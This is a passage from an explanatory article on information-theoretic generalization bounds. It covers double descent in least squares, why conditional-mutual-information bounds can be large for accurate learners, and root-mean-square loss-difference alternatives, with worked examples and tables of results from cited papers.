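Let each input consist of d independent standard normal features. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ², and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. The learner uses least squares, and if several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Its expected squared error on a new point is

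- 1 − n/d + σ²n/(d − n − 1) + σ², if n is at most d − 2
- σ²d/(n − d − 1) + σ², if n is at least d + 2.

Suppose d = 90 and σ² = 0.25. With 50 training points, the expected error is 0.44 + 0.32 + 0.25 = 1.01. With 100 points, it is 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. Doubling the data nearly triples the error, and the learner would now do better to always predict zero, which has an error of 1.25.

The error peaks when n is close to d, because the learner then has barely enough freedom to fit the noisy labels and does so by making some weights very large. When there are far fewer points, it has enough freedom to fit them with small weights. The noise averages out when there are far more points, and the error is down to 0.46 at n = 200. Researchers call this pattern *double descent* because the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

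With a supersample of 100 points, the training sizes before and after retraining, 50 and 100, would have been on either side of this peak. The bound or the test would describe the model trained on 50 points, but the model retrained on all 100 would be much worse. Most learners are far from such a peak, and regularisation, which penalises large weights, can remove it. But anyone who retrains should check the new model, for instance by measuring its agreement with the old one.

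### How to read a reported bound

Six questions are usually enough to work out what a published figure guarantees.

1. Which loss does it limit, held-out loss or true risk?
2. Does it average over datasets, over the posterior, or over neither?
3. Which model does it cover? Look for the number of training points and any added noise.
4. What did the prior see? Check whether it depended on the selector and, if so, whether the authors corrected for that.
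5. What did the model see? Check that the held-out points had no influence on it.
6. Did the authors prove or calculate the information term, or estimate it from a limited number of training runs?

Here are the answers for two of the results described earlier.

| | LeNet-5 on MNIST (Hellström and Durisi) | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (Harutyunyan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bound | 15% error | 16-point gap |
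| Loss | held-out loss | true risk |
| Average | over weight noise, with 95% confidence | over datasets and training runs |
| Model | trained on 30,000 images, with weight noise | trained on 20,000 images, without weight noise |
| Prior | trained on all 60,000 images, with a correction for tuning its variance | no separate prior |
| Data the model saw | its training half | its training half, after earlier training on ImageNet |
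| Information term | calculated exactly from the weights | estimated by retraining |

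## Does a large bound mean that a model generalises badly?

No, a large bound only means that the method failed to prove that the gap is small. The average gap can be nonzero only if the trained model contains information about the coins, but a model can contain a lot of that information and have almost no gap. The contrived threshold algorithm described earlier is one example, and measuring the information in the losses instead of the model avoids the problem in that case. But even with ordinary, accurate algorithms, it can be possible to work out nearly every coin from the losses when they hardly differ between the two halves.

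### A tiny gap that reveals every coin

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, by Hazar Yueksel, includes an example simple enough to work out by hand. Each data point z is a list of d numbers, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, so every point has length 1. A model θ is a point in the same space with length at most 1. Up to a constant, its loss on z is half the squared distance between θ and z. Empirical risk minimisation then returns the average of the n training points. Suppose every sign is random, with plus and minus equally likely.

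For a row with training point z and held-out point z′, the held-out loss minus the training loss is θ·(z − z′). Since θ contains z/n and z·z = 1, this difference includes a term 1/n. The other terms are products of independent random points, which average zero. The difference therefore has mean 1/n and a standard deviation of about √(2/(nd)). Increasing the dimension d shrinks the standard deviation, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but leaves the mean at 1/n.

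The table gives results for n = 1,000, computed with a normal approximation. The bound is the unconditional loss-difference bound, multiplied by 2 because the losses have a range of length 2.

| Dimensions, d | Chance that the sign of a loss difference gives the right coin | Range-scaled bound | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.5% | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 84% | 1.64 | 0.001 |
| 64,000 | almost 100% | 2.35 | 0.001 |

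The average gap is the same in every row of the table, but the bound goes from loose to vacuous. This is because the gap is the mean difference itself, while the information in the bound depends on the size of that difference relative to the noise.

### What accurate learners must reveal

Several impossibility theorems show that no other algorithm can be just as accurate and reveal less for *stochastic convex optimisation*, a class of problems that includes the training-mean example. A model is again a vector in d dimensions, usually of length at most 1. The loss on each data point is a convex function of the model, and it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the model moves. Some algorithms get within ε of the lowest possible true risk using about 1/ε² examples, however large d is.

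Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, studies the ordinary mutual information between model and training data. For every algorithm that reaches accuracy ε with m examples, there is a d-dimensional problem and a data distribution for which this information is at least of order d/(ε⁵m⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses the squared distance to sign vectors, as in the example above, which is an easy problem where every algorithm's average gap is at most of order 1/√m. But if an algorithm has the best possible accuracy, with ε of order 1/√m, the mutual-information bound on its gap is at least of order √d/m^(9/4). With 100 examples and constants ignored, this passes 1 at a billion dimensions.

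A model could contain that much information by storing one very long example. This would add at most one bit to the CMI, so Livni's theorem leaves open whether CMI bounds do better.

Bounds based on CMI and evaluated CMI can be large even when gradient descent generalises well, as *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows. In one example, each data point z has a 1 in one of 2n² positions, chosen at random, and 0 everywhere else. The loss is −θ·z, where θ is the model's parameter vector. After n² small steps from zero, gradient descent returns roughly √n times the average of the n training points. For n = 10,000, each training point has a loss of about −0.01 and nearly every held-out point has a loss of 0. The generalisation gap is therefore only about 0.01, but the losses are enough to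 tell which point in almost every pair was used for training. As a result, both bounds stay above a positive constant however large n is.

Haghifam and colleagues also tried adding normal noise to the final model, as in the 2020 network experiments. In a second example, noise small enough to preserve the loss leaves the CMI at order n, while larger noise changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The conditional PAC-Bayes bound of Grünwald and colleagues also fails on this example.

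*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from gradient descent to every accurate learner, proving that the CMI must be at least of order 1/ε² for some distribution. Learning also requires on the order of 1/ε² examples, so an algorithm that uses no more data than necessary reveals a constant fraction of its coins. With more data, a learner can keep its CMI at that order by training on about 1/ε² random examples and ignoring the rest. The CMI bound then shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. For ε = 0.1, about 100 examples suffice to learn, but the bound falls to 0.1 only at about 10,000, constants aside. Measuring the model's information about one coin at a time does not help, because the same lower bound applies.

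Attias and colleagues construct an adversary that recognises a constant fraction of the training points and rarely mistakes a fresh point for one of them. This rules out the possibility that the model spreads its information so thinly that nobody could identify any particular training point. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for other ways of measuring distance and with far fewer dimensions. A large information term can therefore indicate a privacy risk even when the model generalises well.

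| Work | Learners | Problem | Dimensions | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | every accurate learner | squared distance to sign vectors | any d | order d/(ε⁵m⁶) of ordinary mutual information |
| Haghifam and colleagues | gradient descent | linear loss, one non-zero entry per data point | 2n² | order n of CMI and evaluated CMI |
| Haghifam and colleagues | gradient descent with added noise | a convex loss with a kink | about 1.5n² × 2ⁿ | order n of CMI, unless the noise spoils the loss |
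| Attias and colleagues | every learner accurate with high probability | linear loss | at least order n² log n | order 1/ε² of CMI |
| Attias and colleagues | every learner accurate with high probability | strongly convex loss | at least order n² log n | order 1/ε of CMI |
| Voitovych and colleagues | every learner within order 1/√n of the best risk | linear loss | order n log(1/ξ), where ξ is the chance of flagging a fresh point | the identity of a constant fraction of the training points |

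In classification, by contrast, Voitovych and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn a class of VC dimension v while exposing at most about v log² n training points, again ignoring constants. For thresholds, the log² n factor is not needed, which fits the earlier result that the smallest-positive-example algorithm reveals less than 2 bits.

### Accurate learners and their losses

Yueksel proves that, for a class of linear problems, a model's losses do not contain much less information than the model itself. The theorems for all accurate learners do not establish this, because they concern only the model. The loss in these problems is a smooth convex function of θ·z with a non-zero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, with or without a penalty on the length of θ. The result requires the number of dimensions to be at least a fixed multiple of n, and n to be of the order needed to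 reach accuracy ε.

A model can generalise well even when its bound is large. For every accurate learner in this class, there is a distribution on which the loss-difference CMI, summed over the rows, is of order n bits. The range-scaled bounds therefore stay above a positive constant. Fast-rate bounds do not vanish either, because they divide an information term of order n by n. Yet the average gap is at most 4L/√n for every distribution on vectors of length at most 1, where L is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of θ·z. With L = 1 and a million examples, the gap is at most 0.004. Yueksel proved the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

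The proof compares the mean of the loss differences with their typical size. An accurate learner has to work out the centre of an unknown distribution from its training points. A *fingerprinting* argument, borrowed from research on privacy, shows that its model must then lean towards those particular points. On average over the distributions used in the proof, held-out loss therefore exceeds training loss by at least order ε. Accuracy also keeps the model close to the best one, which limits the root-mean-square loss difference to order ε. With Δᵢ for the loss difference in row i, and σᵢ for the sign set by its coin, the information in nats satisfies

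I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ) ≥ (E[σᵢΔᵢ])²/(2E[Δᵢ²]).

The mean and the typical size are both of order ε, so their ratio does not shrink, and each row reveals at least a fixed amount of information on average. In the training-mean example with 64,000 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.48 nats, and the actual information is almost 0.69 nats.

The theorem applies only to learners that are accurate across a whole family of distributions. A learner that always returns the best model for one distribution is perfectly accurate on that distribution and reveals nothing about its training data, but it fails on others. The dimension condition is also necessary, up to a logarithmic factor. With far fewer dimensions, a learner can round its model to a coarse grid and stay accurate while revealing much less than n bits.

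The proved constant is about 0.0004 bits per row for the squared-distance loss, whereas Yueksel's measurements, described earlier, gave about 0.9 bits per row with 50 to 3,000 training points. The range-scaled bounds were 128 to 6,290 times the average gap.

### Scaling by the typical loss difference

The range-scaled bounds fail here because they multiply the information by the largest possible loss difference, while the actual differences are tiny. In the example with 64,000 dimensions, they are so small that adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each one cuts the information from 0.69 to about 0.005 nats per row, without changing the average gap.

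One repair is to rearrange the inequality above:

|E[R − T]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2E[Δᵢ²] I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ)).

This bound replaces the range with the root-mean-square loss difference. But there is a simpler bound that uses no information at all, because the mean of a quantity can't exceed its root mean square:

|E[R − T]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √E[Δᵢ²].

A coin flip carries at most 0.69 nats of information, so the information term can raise the simpler bound by up to 18%. It lowers the bound only when a row reveals less than 0.5 nats. For the training-mean example with n = 1,000 and an average gap of 0.001, the bounds are as follows:

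| Dimensions, d | Scaled by the root mean square, with information | Root mean square alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0010 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 |
| 64,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

The information term improves the bound about sixteenfold in eight dimensions, where the loss differences are mostly noise, but makes it slightly worse in 64,000 dimensions. Yueksel's theorem concerns problems like the 64,000-dimensional one. Averaged over the distributions in the proof, the bounds with and without the information term both have the same order as the gap, so the term does not improve the order. In the measurements, the root mean square alone was only 12–13% above the gap.

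Wang and Mao, in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, had earlier also blamed the range, which they replace with measures of stability. In the gradient-descent example with 10,000 points, replacing one point changes any loss by at most about 0.01, so one of their bounds is at most about 0.012, close to the actual gap of 0.01. But stability alone already limits the gap to 0.01, so here too the information isn't needed to bound it.

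Yueksel's lower bound does not apply to these stability-based bounds or to bounds that measure information after randomly projecting and rounding the model, as in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025).

### Deep networks

None of these theorems shows that a bound fails for a particular trained network. They concern convex problems, and most use a worst-case distribution that may depend on the learner. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and the images in CIFAR-10 were not chosen to make a learner reveal its training set. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the prediction-based bound was about three times the gap, which is loose but far below the ratios Yueksel measured.

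Haghifam and colleagues say that their results cast some doubt on analysing deep learning by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. The doubt is reasonable, since in any setting the noise has to hide the training data without making the model much worse. But for 100 training points, their example would need about 2 × 10³⁴ dimensions, compared with 25 million weights in ResNet-50. They leave open how few dimensions would be enough.

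The choice of loss also matters. The training-mean learner's coins can be inferred from loss differences of about 0.001, but under the 0–1 loss every difference is either 0 or ±1. Suppose a network makes no training errors and has a true risk of 1%. Its loss difference is then non-zero in 1% of rows on average, so E[Δᵢ²] = 0.01, and Wang and Mao's exact formula for zero training loss gives an information of 0.0069 nats per row. The range-scaled bound is 11.8%, the root mean square alone gives 10%, and combining the two gives 1.2%. In this case, a large information term would mean a large gap.
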